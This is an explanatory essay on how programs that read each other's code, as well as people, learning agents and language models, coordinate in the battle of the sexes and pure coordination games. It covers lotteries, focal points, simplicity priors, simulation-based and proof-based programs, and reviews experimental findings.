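People who meet repeatedly can share the better outcome without a lottery. In the running battle of the sexes, they can meet at A one week and at B the next, for an average payoff of 2 each. They still have to settle whose preferred place comes first. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) analyses a strategy in which the players randomise until they choose the same place, then alternate.

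Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Under Lau and Mui's formula, each player then chooses their own favourite with probability about 0.57 until the first match, compared with 3/4 in the one-round equilibrium. The average payoff, with later rounds weighted less, is about 1.81 instead of 3/4. A player loses less by giving way first when the players expect to take turns.

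*Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (Romero and Zhang, 2018) cites experiments in which as many as 60% of pairs mismatched in a single round. However, one study it cites found turn-taking in more than 80% of cases in repeated symmetric games.

In a lopsided game, players can take turns in more than one way. With payoffs of (4, 1) at A and (1, 2) at B, alternating averages (2.5, 1.5), the same as a lottery with equal chances. Meeting at A once and then at B three times averages (1.75, 1.75), the same as a lottery that equalizes expected payoffs. The players have to agree on a pattern as well as on whose turn it is.

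### How people handle lopsided games

Romero and Zhang tested this problem with 144 students. If the two players matched on one option, player 1 got 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points, depending on the game, and player 2 got nothing. If they matched on the other, player 2 got 10 points and player 1 got nothing. If they failed to match, each player lost a point. Each student played five games, one with each prize for player 1, and had a different partner each time. The games lasted between 67 and 142 rounds, and the partners could not talk.

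With a prize of 20, three principles recommend different patterns:

| Principle | Pattern | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Always choose player 1's favourite | 20, 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Alternate | 10, 5 |
| Equal payoff | Player 1's favourite once, then player 2's twice | 6.7, 6.7 |

Among participants playing their first game, roughly 60% of pairs settled on one of these principles when the prizes were equal. When player 1's prize was five times as large, only about 30% did. Across all the unequal games, 23% of pairs settled on equal opportunity, 18% on equal payoff and 5% on efficiency. About half either reached no stable pattern or got stuck in mismatches.

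One pair playing for prizes of 20 and 10 closely resembles the two programs with different thresholds. One participant kept alternating, while the other held out for equal payoffs and later described the strategy as "Try to make everyone earn equal money". They mismatched so often that each averaged 4.5, less than either would have earned if both had followed the other's principle.

Participants' previous games influenced which fairness principle they used. Half the participants began with equal prizes and moved towards unequal ones, while the other half played in the opposite order. In the unequal games, 34% of pairs in the first group settled on equal opportunity and 14% on equal payoff, compared with 12% and 22% in the second group. Two programmers who have learned from different games might therefore bring different ideas of fairness to the same game.

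People can also follow lotteries they would probably not have chosen. Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), in *Fairness versus efficiency*, studied a game in which two people each get 10 if at least one of them volunteers, but volunteering costs 5. The experimenters publicly recommended who should volunteer, picking the person at random, with either equal odds or odds of 90 to 10. If both people followed the recommendations, each could expect 7.5 under the equal odds, while under the unequal odds one could expect 9.5 and the other 5.5.

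Both lotteries improved results compared with no recommendations. Participants followed them at similar rates, though they were more pessimistic about whether others would follow the unequal one. These results are encouraging for arbitrary odds, but volunteering guarantees 5 whatever the other person does, while neither move in the battle of the sexes is safe in this way. Kurz and colleagues also describe a battle-of-the-sexes experiment by Anbarci and colleagues, in which participants followed recommendations with equal odds less often when the two matches were more unequal.

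An unequal arrangement can also break down after people have settled into it. Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024), in *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, had members of two groups play an anti-coordination game for 100 rounds. Conventions emerged in which one group took the better-paid action and the other the worse-paid one. After 50 rounds, the experimenters changed the gap between the two payoffs. Widening it disrupted coordination, and members of the disadvantaged group started the disruption.

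A player who cares only about their own payoff would have no immediate reason to break a match, since doing so gives them 0. The equilibrium argument for LotteryBot assumes such players. Programmers who dislike unequal treatment might refuse a lottery even when accepting it would give them a higher payoff.

### Agents trained with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues studied how the same disagreement affects learning agents. They imagine two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them against each other. Their simplest lopsided game gives payoffs of (4, 1) for one match and (2, 2) for the other. Maximising the total payoff selects the first match, and maximising the worse-off player's payoff selects the second. Choosing between them with a fair coin flip maximises the Nash product.

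They trained agents on this game, repeated over many rounds, and on a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, the agents have to reach a shared coin together, and one of them benefits more from it. Each can also collect another kind of coin alone. Some agents learned to maximise the total payoff, while others also gave weight to equality. One training method included punishing an opponent who stopped cooperating.

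Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in an ordinary coin game. In the lopsided games, they did slightly worse when they had the same goal and much worse when their goals differed, partly because agents could mistake a different idea of fairness for defection and punish it.

In the coin game, the result depended on which agent held which goal. The researchers scored each pair so that 1 meant the best possible result under at least one of the two goals. The score was 0.12 when the first agent maximised the total payoff and the second valued equality, and 0.92 when the goals were swapped. The second pairing probably scored higher because the agent that gained more was willing to share and the other didn't ask for more, which left no conflict to resolve.

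Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a set of acceptable goals. If such an agent detected that its opponent was following another goal in the set, it chose again at random instead of punishing. Replacing an agent that maximised the total with a flexible one raised the score against an agent that valued equality from 0.12 to 0.91. However, an agent that accepts either goal ends up following its opponent's if the opponent accepts only one, so each company has a reason to make its own agent less flexible.

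Later studies tested language models. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 failed to take turns in the repeated battle of the sexes, even with a partner that alternated between the options. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated games, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

These results may be weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable than the ones tested. The tested models also learned about their partners from earlier moves, whereas programs that read each other's code could detect before their first move that they follow different fairness rules.

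### Freaky Fairness

A LessWrong contributor tried to avoid such disagreements by writing a single fairness rule into programs that recognise their own copies. According to *Freaky unfairness*, a later post that found an error in the proposal, the Freaky Fairness algorithm first calculates the security value of every group of players. A group's security value is the total payoff it can guarantee itself if everyone else works against it.

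The program then reads the other programs' code. If all of them are exact copies, they choose the outcome with the highest total payoff and make payments to each other so that each player receives their Shapley value, which is the amount they add when the players join a group one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If any programs are not copies, the copies hold the combined payoff of those programs down to their security value.

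In the lopsided game, the security value is 4/5 for player 1, 2/3 for player 2 and 5 for the pair. Player 1 adds 4/5 by joining first and 5 − 2/3 = 13/3 by joining second. Player 1's share is the average of the two, about 2.57, which leaves about 2.43 for player 2. To reach this division, both programs play A and player 1 pays player 2 about 1.43.

Both players do better than under any lottery that gives them equal payoffs, because they can always choose the outcome with the higher total. But the method works only if the payoffs are in money or something else the players can transfer, since no lottery between the two matches can produce (2.57, 2.43).

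Freaky Fairness also works only if both programmers choose exactly the same rule. Suppose player 2's programmer writes a similar program that splits the total equally, giving each player 2.5. The two rules' payoffs differ by only about 0.07 per player, but because the rules don't match, each program holds the other player to their security value, and the players get 0.8 and 0.67.

According to the original proposal, no group of players could gain by deviating together. *Freaky unfairness* gives a counterexample in which three players each nominate someone for a $300 prize, and anyone with at least two nominations wins it. Three copies of the program would get $100 each. If one player deviates, the other two can keep the whole prize. But if two deviate together, they can take $150 each, and the remaining copy can't stop them.

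No other division solves this, because any two players can take the full $300 and no three-way split gives every pair that much. The proposal's author accepted the correction. Everyone using Freaky Fairness is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium in this example, since a player who deviates alone gets nothing.

Another objection applies even with two players. If player 1 can prove what program it will use before player 2 submits, player 1 can choose one that always plays A and never pays. Player 2's best reply is also to play A, which gives player 2 1 instead of 2.43 and gives player 1 4. Each player therefore has a reason to be the first to prove that it has committed to an unfair program.

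Player 2 could try to prevent this by committing in advance to play B against any such program. If player 1 believes the threat, player 1 no longer gains by making the unfair commitment. If player 1 makes it anyway, both get 0. The program game avoids this race to commit first by requiring both players to submit at the same time, but it doesn't remove the expectations they already have of each other.

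Roth and Schoumaker imagine someone who has received 80% of the money in many earlier negotiations. If everyone knows this, a new partner who has to write down a demand takes a large risk by asking for more than 20%. In their experiment, they changed what bargainers expected from their opponents and found that different expectations led to different divisions.

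## The case that obvious programs will be chosen by both sides

Programmers who have never dealt with each other have no past bargains to go on, but they may still expect one program more than another. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate without talking by picking a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails, imagining that they would win a prize if they matched a partner's answer, and 36 of them said heads. The payoffs don't favour heads, but people usually say it before tails.

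Programs might stand out in the same way. If so, the two programmers arranging a meeting would not need to agree on a slot. Each would write the program that seemed most obvious, called a focal program, and trust the other to do the same.

### How well people match

A common measure of success is the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

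Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Two of Schelling's 42 people, picked at random, would match with probability (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 0.75. People who flipped coins would match half the time.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) showed that people look for focal points deliberately. They asked one group of students to give any answer they liked and another to try to match an unknown partner's answer. Asked to name a day of the year, about 6% of the first group and 44% of the second wrote 25 December. Asked to name a flower, 35% of the first group and 67% of the second wrote "rose".

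These are pure coordination problems. Schelling also tried a version in which one partner would get $3 for matching on heads and $2 for matching on tails, while the other would get the reverse. Most people in both roles still chose heads (16 of 22 in the first and 15 of 22 in the second), but a random pair would match only 58% of the time.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how large the difference in payoffs has to be before a label stops helping players match. Participants chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. In the unequal games, player 1 earned more from Y and player 2 earned more from X. The last column of the table gives the matching rate in the mixed equilibrium, where players ignore the labels.

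| Payoffs from a match | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Expected matches | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5.10 for the favourite, $5 for the other | 78% | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| $6 for the favourite, $5 for the other | 33% | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| $10 for the favourite, $5 for the other | 36% | 60% | 47% | 44% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make people coordinate less often than they would have by flipping coins. Most people chose their partner's favourite when the difference was ten cents, but their own when it was larger.

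In the battle of the sexes, the programmers therefore shouldn't count on a label to choose between A and B. But they might rely on a label to choose among LotteryBot templates with even odds, because that choice is a pure coordination game. The ten-cent game suggests that the odds should be exactly even. If one template gave player 1's favourite a 51% chance and an equally obvious template gave it 49%, each programmer would again slightly prefer a different template.

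### Writing the obvious program

Programs are harder to match than calls of heads or tails, because the programmers have to agree on several decisions. LotteryBot's programmers have to decide where to write the bit, whether equal bits mean A or B, and what to do when the templates differ. Suppose each decision has an answer as obvious as heads, so that two programmers agree on it with probability 0.75, independently of the other decisions. They agree on all of them with probability 0.42 if there are three decisions and 0.32 if there are four. The lottery gives each player an expected payoff of 2 if the templates match and 0 otherwise, so its overall expected payoff is 0.84 with three decisions, which is better than the mixed equilibrium's 0.75, and 0.63 with four, which is worse.

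The looser LotteryBot reads only the marked digit, so the programmers have fewer decisions to guess, but they still have to mark the digit the same way and give equal bits the same meaning.

A programmer can also reason about whole programs at once, by assigning a probability to each program the other might submit and choosing the program that does best against this prior. Suppose player 1's programmer thinks that player 2 will use one of three even-odds templates, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The first is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If player 2's programmer has the same prior and reasons the same way, they both submit the first template and each get 2.

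A slight lean towards one template is therefore enough for the programs to match, as long as both programmers lean the same way. If player 2's programmer assigns 35% probability to the first template and 40% to the second, the two programs never match, even though the programmers' estimates are close.

Simplicity is a natural basis for a common prior. A standard simplicity prior gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so a programmer choosing among similar schemes picks the shortest. If several schemes are equally short, the programmer can pick one at random. With two tied schemes, each player's expected payoff is then 2/2 = 1. With three, it is 2/3, which is again less than the expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

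But the shortest programs in the battle of the sexes are "always play A" and "always play B", not lotteries. These two are equally long, and a simplicity prior gives them most of the weight. A programmer who expects them can add a few lines that recognise a constant program and make the same move, which gives an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 if both are equally likely. But if player 2 expects player 1 to do this, player 2 can submit "always play B" and get 3.

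### Shortest in which language?

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Suppose two programmers both want the shortest fair lottery, and both number the moves 0 for A and 1 for B. One thinks in C, where `a^b`, which gives 1 if the bits a and b differ, is one character shorter than the equality test `a==b`. The other thinks in Pascal, which counts a true statement as 1 and where the equality test `a=b` is one character shorter than `a<>b`, the test for a difference. The first programmer would therefore choose `a^b` and the second `a=b`, which give opposite moves for the same bits.

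The C programmer therefore chooses the rule that plays A when the bits agree, and the Pascal programmer chooses the rule that plays B when the bits agree. Even if the programs accept each other's templates, they make opposite moves whatever the bits are, so both players get 0.

A result called the invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program in language U that produces the text x, and let K_V(x) be the same for language V. If both languages are general-purpose, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

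K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in V that reads and runs U code. Putting this interpreter in front of any U program turns it into a V program with the same output. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. An interpreter for V written in U gives a similar limit with U and V exchanged.

For long texts, this makes the choice of language unimportant. If the interpreter is 5,000 characters long and the shortest program for a text is a million, the language changes the length by at most half a percent. But a lottery template may take only 200 characters. Under the theorem, if two templates take 190 and 210 characters in one language, the first could be the longer one in another. A language designer can even make any scheme the simplest program in that language by giving it a one-symbol command.

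Defenders of simplicity can reply that the rules of a program game specify a language, so both programmers can rank schemes by length in that language, whatever they use at home. This removes the disagreement over whether to measure length in C or Pascal, but the programmers still have to count the same thing, such as characters or instructions, and break ties in the same way. "Always play A" and "always play B" are equally long in almost any language. Choosing the alphabetically first would break the tie, and this may well be obvious enough in pure coordination, but in the battle of the sexes it favours player 1.

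### Agents that train separately

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when agents train separately. An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can develop conventions that no other agent shares. In zero-shot coordination, agents from separate training runs have to work together the first time they meet. Their designers may agree on a training method beforehand, but not on labels for the moves.

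Hu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a game that has ten levers. Two players earn a reward if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent that trains with its own copies settles on one of the nine. If it is paired with an agent from another training run that settled on one of the nine at random, they pull the same lever with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11.

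Their method, Other-Play, removes arbitrary labels during training. The agent plays with a copy of itself, but the trainer shuffles the names of any options that are interchangeable in the game. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E_φ[J(π, φ(π))],

where J is the expected joint payoff and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. An agent that pulls one of the nine levers expects only 1/9, because its partner's lever could be any of them after the shuffle. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one of its kind, so no relabelling moves it. The agent learns to pull it, and so does every other agent trained in this way.

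Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints and can score at most 25. Agents trained in separate runs of an existing method scored about 2.5 when paired. Adding Other-Play raised the score to about 15.

Other-Play ignores the cues that Schelling's participants used. It treats heads and tails as interchangeable, so players using it would match at most half the time, while people matched 75% of the time. Ignoring labels is sensible if the players might have different names for the options. But programmers who receive the same written rules share the labels A and B, and would lose a way to coordinate by ignoring them.

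Removing labels doesn't always leave a single choice either. In the battle of the sexes, a program could use HashBot's odd-or-even rule to decide whose favourite slot to pick. This rule doesn't mention A, B or either player's number, so it stays the same if the players trade places and the slots trade names. The same is true of the rule with "odd" and "even" swapped. Both rules are fair, but a program using one will always mismatch with a program using the other.

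Treutlein and colleagues (2021) found this kind of gap in Other-Play. They formally defined the problem of coordinating without shared labels and showed that Other-Play doesn't solve it, because several incompatible policies can all maximise its objective. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they defined it. But zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that their definition didn't capture its goal. They offered an informal alternative and left a precise one to later work.

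### Focal points in language models

Two programmers might both ask a language model to choose for them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions. The task was to pick any answer, to guess what a partner would pick, or to coordinate with the partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

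In the main comparison, seven open-weight models made matching choices more often than people did when both were told only to pick an option. This advantage shrank when both were told to coordinate. The models then did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people drew on cultural associations and the models tended to choose options that seemed central.

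Raising the reasoning level of GPT-oss-120B didn't help it coordinate in Aharon and colleagues' experiments. The model often wrote an elaborate argument and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option. Since the order of the options varied, two copies following that rule could choose different answers. Telling the models to choose the option most relevant to human culture helped them coordinate as well as people or better. Models from the same family also matched each other more often than models from different families. Two programmers who can't talk may therefore gain more from happening to use similar models than from having their models reason more.

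Aharon and colleagues also used a game with conflicting interests. Two players are placed at different spots on a 9 × 9 board with several valuable disks, and each privately decides who should get each disk. If they agree about a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, each player loses 20% of the disk's value. The researchers paired models with choices that students had made in an earlier study. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player.

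GPT-oss-20B, a smaller version of the model, earned about 28.5 points on average, almost the same as GPT-oss-120B. But the students' side earned only 18.8 with the smaller model, compared with 32.0 with the larger one. Distance seems to work better than the labels X and Y did in the unequal games, perhaps because it gives each player something, while a battle of the sexes played once has only one thing to divide.

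### Language models in the battle of the sexes

Most experiments in which language models play the battle of the sexes repeat the game. The published version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) looks more closely at why GPT-4 didn't take turns. Each pair played ten rounds, and a match gave one player 10 points and the other 7. Two copies of GPT-4 matched in 60% of rounds. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched half the time.

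GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's alternating moves from round 5 when asked to, and from round 3 when it watched the same game as an outsider. But it didn't use these predictions to choose its own moves unless the researchers asked for one before each move. With that prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and its matching rate with the alternating partner rose from 50% to 80%. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against this version matched more often and scored higher than those who played against ordinary GPT-4.

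Exchanging messages doesn't necessarily help models coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), pairs of GPT-4o models that couldn't communicate went from almost never coordinating to coordinating moderately often over repeated rounds, much as in *FAIRGAME*. Pairs that could exchange messages improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. The result is tentative because the researchers ran fewer trials of this game than of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Still, it counts against the idea that one message will always produce coordination, at least for models of that generation.

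Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a larger and more recent test in which 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played 38 games. The models' cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Their success rates in coordination games varied much less, from 62% to 85%.

Those rates are hard to apply to programmers who meet once. They combine results from six games. Two are versions of the battle of the sexes and one is a focal-point game, but another is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins by failing to match. The games lasted ten or twenty rounds. Affonso also shuffled the order of the options, so a model couldn't use "the first option" as a focal point. The strongest models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition.

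### Language models that write programs

Experiments in which models read each other's strategies come closer to a program game, but they have mostly used base games that aren't coordination games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, for example, used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. They mention a benchmark called MLGym in which models write code to play the battle of the sexes, but the opponents move at random, so no program can stand out to both sides.

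Their results do suggest that models can recognise an obvious program. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and this fell to 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. A program that uses a language model to read its opponent might therefore recognise an equivalent program despite the small differences in wording that make CliqueBot fail. Models made more mistakes about strategies that randomise.

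In the experiments where models wrote programs, each model revised its program over ten rounds and saw the opponent's previous program before each revision. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the models increasingly built their response to the opponent into the next version. About 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. Two programmers who submit once, at the same time, can't adjust to each other this way.

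In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write programs for three coordination games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The programs reached the best possible outcome in all three. Two of the games have a single best outcome, as Hi-Lo does. The third has two equally good ones, each paying 10, and the players lose points if they aim for different ones.

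The programs solved even this game after a single update, but the model rewrote one player's program while the other player's stayed fixed, and it could read the fixed program. It therefore only had to find the best reply to a known move. Lin and colleagues show that a model can adapt to code it has read. They don't show whether two models would write compatible programs independently.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. This isn't a coordination game either, because the recipient makes no move and the dictator can't lose by failing to match, but the strategies can still refer to each other in a circle.

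One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the rule allows them either to both share or to both take. A proof-based program such as FairBot needs Löb's theorem to settle such a case. Here, the language model judged that the two would share. Glass had three models judge all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. Neither disagreed about Mirror and its copy.

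This is some evidence that different models find the same reading of an ambiguous strategy obvious. But sharing gives the two players a higher total payoff than taking, so the models may have chosen it for that reason. When two "I will match you" strategies meet in the battle of the sexes, neither way of matching gives a higher total payoff, so a judge would have to choose whose favourite to use.

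Glass also studied what authors would write if each expected the others to favour strategies that do well against the expected mix. If authors respond strongly to payoffs, two different mixes can sustain themselves. About 80% of 2,000 random starting expectations led to a mix in which strategies that punish unconditional generosity do well, and about 20% led to one in which strategies that protect it do well. Authors who reason the same way can therefore still arrive at strategies that punish each other if they start with different expectations of what others are likely to write.

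## What happens when two programs follow different conventions

Two sensible programs can follow different conventions if their authors had different expectations. Pure coordination is the simplest game for studying the result because the players have no conflict of interest, so any failure must come from the conventions. Each player's expected payoff is the probability of a match, which is 1/2 if both players flip coins.

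In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says programs should ideally tolerate small differences, so that a player who cooperates "in slightly the wrong way" still gets a good outcome. How much difference a program tolerates depends on whether it compares texts, or simulates or proves things about its opponent.

### Comparing texts

A CliqueBot for this game might play A against an exact copy and flip a coin against anything else. Suppose there are k equally natural ways to write it, and each programmer picks one at random. The texts are identical with probability 1/k. Otherwise the programs treat each other as strangers and match half the time, so the overall probability of a match is

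1/k + (1 − 1/k) × 1/2 = (k + 1)/(2k).

This is 0.75 with two versions, 0.55 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred, although both programmers wanted A all along.

Barasz and colleagues describe a world of such programs as "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but in pure coordination this helps only if both programs accept each other. If player 1's program accepts player 2's and plays A, while player 2's program still flips a coin, they match half the time, as before. Two programs also cannot each contain the other's full text plus some code of their own, because each would have to be longer than the other. The lists would have to describe families of programs instead of giving their full texts.

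Removing the check solves the spacing problem, but a program that always plays A never matches one that always plays B. A program must respond to what the other program does if it is to handle differences in both slots and spacing.

### Simulating each other

The programs that Oesterheld proposed do this by running their opponent. They are called grounded programs, because a small chance of stopping keeps the simulations from going on forever:

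```
def Grounded(opponent_source):
    with probability e:
        return my_default
    otherwise:
        return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

When two grounded programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program stops with probability e, so the chain ends after an average of (1 − e)/e simulations, or 99 when e = 0.01. The last program in the chain plays its default, and every earlier program copies that move.

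In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the grounded program cooperates by default. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always defects against the grounded program gets 3 with probability e and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2e on average. If e is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 2 from cooperating, so two grounded programs are in equilibrium.

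In pure coordination, two grounded programs with default A always match. Every chain ends at A, whichever program it ends with, and each earlier step copies A. The programs match even if their programmers use different spacing, languages or values of e.

Now suppose player 1's default is A and player 2's is B. Player 1's program plays A if its chain ends at player 1's program, which happens after an even number of simulations. The probability is

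e + e(1 − e)² + e(1 − e)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − e).

It plays B with the remaining probability, (1 − e)/(2 − e). For player 2's program, the two probabilities are the other way round. If the programs draw their random numbers independently, they match with probability

2 × 1/(2 − e) × (1 − e)/(2 − e) = 2(1 − e)/(2 − e)².

The probability that the two programs choose the same action is 0.444 for e = 0.5 and 0.4986 for e = 0.1. It approaches 1/2 as e shrinks but never reaches it, so two programs that try to copy each other match slightly less often than two fair coin flips would.

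The programs fail to coordinate because each copies a move from its own simulation, which may differ from the move the other program actually plays. For example, player 1's program may copy B from its simulation while player 2's actual program copies A from its own. Oesterheld tells Filan that the exchange a program simulates is "complete fiction" without shared randomness.

Simulation helps much more when there are many slots. Suppose the week has 40, and each programmer picks a default at random. Two programs that always play their own slot match with probability 1/40. Two grounded programs with a small e match with probability of about

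1/40 + 39/40 × 1/2 ≈ 0.51.

Simulation reduces the 40 slots to the two defaults, so the programs don't need to interpret each other's text or agree on a list of slots. The failures come from choosing between those two defaults.

Unequal values of e help with that choice too. If player 1's program stops with probability e₁ and player 2's with probability e₂, player 1's program plays A with probability

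e₁/(e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂).

With e₁ = 0.1 and e₂ = 0.001, nearly every chain ends at player 1's program, so both players usually choose its default, and they match about 98% of the time. Programmers who don't care which slot is chosen could therefore draw e at random from a wide range and write it into the code. If each picks one of 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 0.000001, programs with different defaults match about 87% of the time. Small values take more computing time, and two programs with the smallest value each start a chain of about a million simulations on average. In the battle of the sexes, each programmer would want the larger e, because it makes their own favourite outcome more likely.

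### One random sequence for both programs

The simulated moves differed from the real ones because the programs used independent random numbers. One possible fix is to give both programs the same numbers. Cooper and colleagues study programs that receive a shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program simulates T rounds, where T is how many numbers come before the first one below e. When it runs another program, it passes on the sequence with numbers removed from the front, which places the simulated program in an earlier round.

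A grounded program can use the same device. Suppose e = 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.48, 0.03, so T = 2. Player 1's program doesn't stop at 0.62, so it runs player 2's program on the sequence from 0.48. That program doesn't stop either, so it runs player 1's program on the sequence from 0.03. This copy stops and plays its default, A, so player 1 plays A. Player 2's program goes through the same steps with the roles swapped, ends at player 2's default, and plays B.

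| T | Player 1's chain ends at | Player 1 plays | Player 2's chain ends at | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Program 1 | A | Program 2 | B |
| 1 | Program 2 | B | Program 1 | A |
| 2 | Program 1 | A | Program 2 | B |
| 3 | Program 2 | B | Program 1 | A |

The two chains always have the same length, so they end at opposite programs and the players never match. Sharing the random numbers reduces the probability of a match from almost 1/2 to 0.

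Cooper and colleagues see shared random numbers as an advantage. In one example, three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. With private random numbers, a pirate can run with probability 3/4 and expect more than 10. The other two each simulate the pirate with their own numbers, so their simulations often disagree with each other and with what the pirate does. As a result, they often fail to hire lawyers together. With a shared sequence, the two simulations agree, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

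A shared sequence ensures that the two pirates who punish make the same decision, as they have to. It doesn't help two programs with different defaults, because one has to keep its default while the other gives way, and the sequence makes both keep their defaults or both give way.

Small disagreements about how to use the sequence can therefore help. If e₁ is larger than e₂, the chains no longer always stop together, and the probability of a match is

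(e₁ − e₂)/(e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂).

This is 0 when the two values are equal, but about 0.83 when e₁ = 0.1 and e₂ = 0.01. If the programmers use two unrelated public sequences, the programs match almost half the time, as in the independent case. Oesterheld makes this point about unrelated sequences in a correction to the transcript of the interview with Filan.

If the programs instead used the shared numbers as a public coin, they would always match, provided both programmers had chosen the same rule for reading the coin.

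### Proving what the other will do

A proof-based program can also try to adapt. The earlier example, which plays A if it can prove that the other program plays A and otherwise plays B, searches for only one kind of proof. The following program searches for both:

```
def ProofA(opponent_source):
    if there is a proof that the opponent plays A:
        return A
    if there is a proof that the opponent plays B:
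        return B
    return A
```

ProofB is the same program with A and B swapped, so it searches for a proof of B first and falls back on B. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines similar programs for games with more moves, using several formulas to express which move a program makes.

Two ProofA programs both play A, even if they are written in different languages. Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots, because a proof that both play A would make each program's first search succeed. By the same reasoning, two ProofB programs both play B.

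The argument fails when ProofA meets ProofB. Suppose there were a proof that both play A. ProofA would play A, but ProofB searches for a proof that ProofA plays B before it searches for a proof that ProofA plays A. If the system is consistent, it can't contain both proofs. But a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that ProofB's first search fails. Without that step it can't derive that ProofB plays A, so the condition for Löb's theorem doesn't hold. An argument that both play B fails in the same way at ProofA's first search.

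Provability logic, which studies statements about what a system can prove, gives a way to calculate what happens instead. As Arbital's *Modal combat* explains, an algorithm can settle any question in this logic. For programs like these, the calculation goes level by level. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at all lower levels. The moves eventually stop changing from one level to the next, and if the proof system is sound, these final moves are the ones the programs make.

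*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on this method, compares the levels to layers of imagination. A player imagines the opponent, then imagines the opponent imagining the player, and so on. The highest level represents reality, and the lower levels represent what the players imagine.

| Level | ProofA can prove that ProofB plays | ProofA plays | ProofB can prove that ProofA plays | ProofB plays |
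|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both A and B | A | Both A and B | B |
| 1 | B | B | A | A |
| 2 | Neither | A | Neither | B |
| 3 and above | Neither | A | Neither | B |

At level 0, both searches would succeed, so each program acts on the one it runs first. At level 1, the only lower level is 0, where ProofA played A and ProofB played B. Each program can therefore prove what the other plays and adapts to it, so ProofA plays B and ProofB plays A. At level 2, each program has made both moves at lower levels, so neither statement is provable. Both programs return to their defaults and play them at every higher level too. When the programs actually run, neither finds a proof, so they play their defaults and fail to coordinate.

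The search order and the default on the last line are separate choices. Suppose ProofB still searches for B first, but its last line returns A. Levels 0 and 1 stay the same, and from level 2 onwards both programs play A. If both programs search in the same order, they match whatever their defaults are, because their first searches succeed. The programs therefore need to agree on only one of the two choices. Programmers who make each choice at random match with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 if they always default to the slot they search for first.

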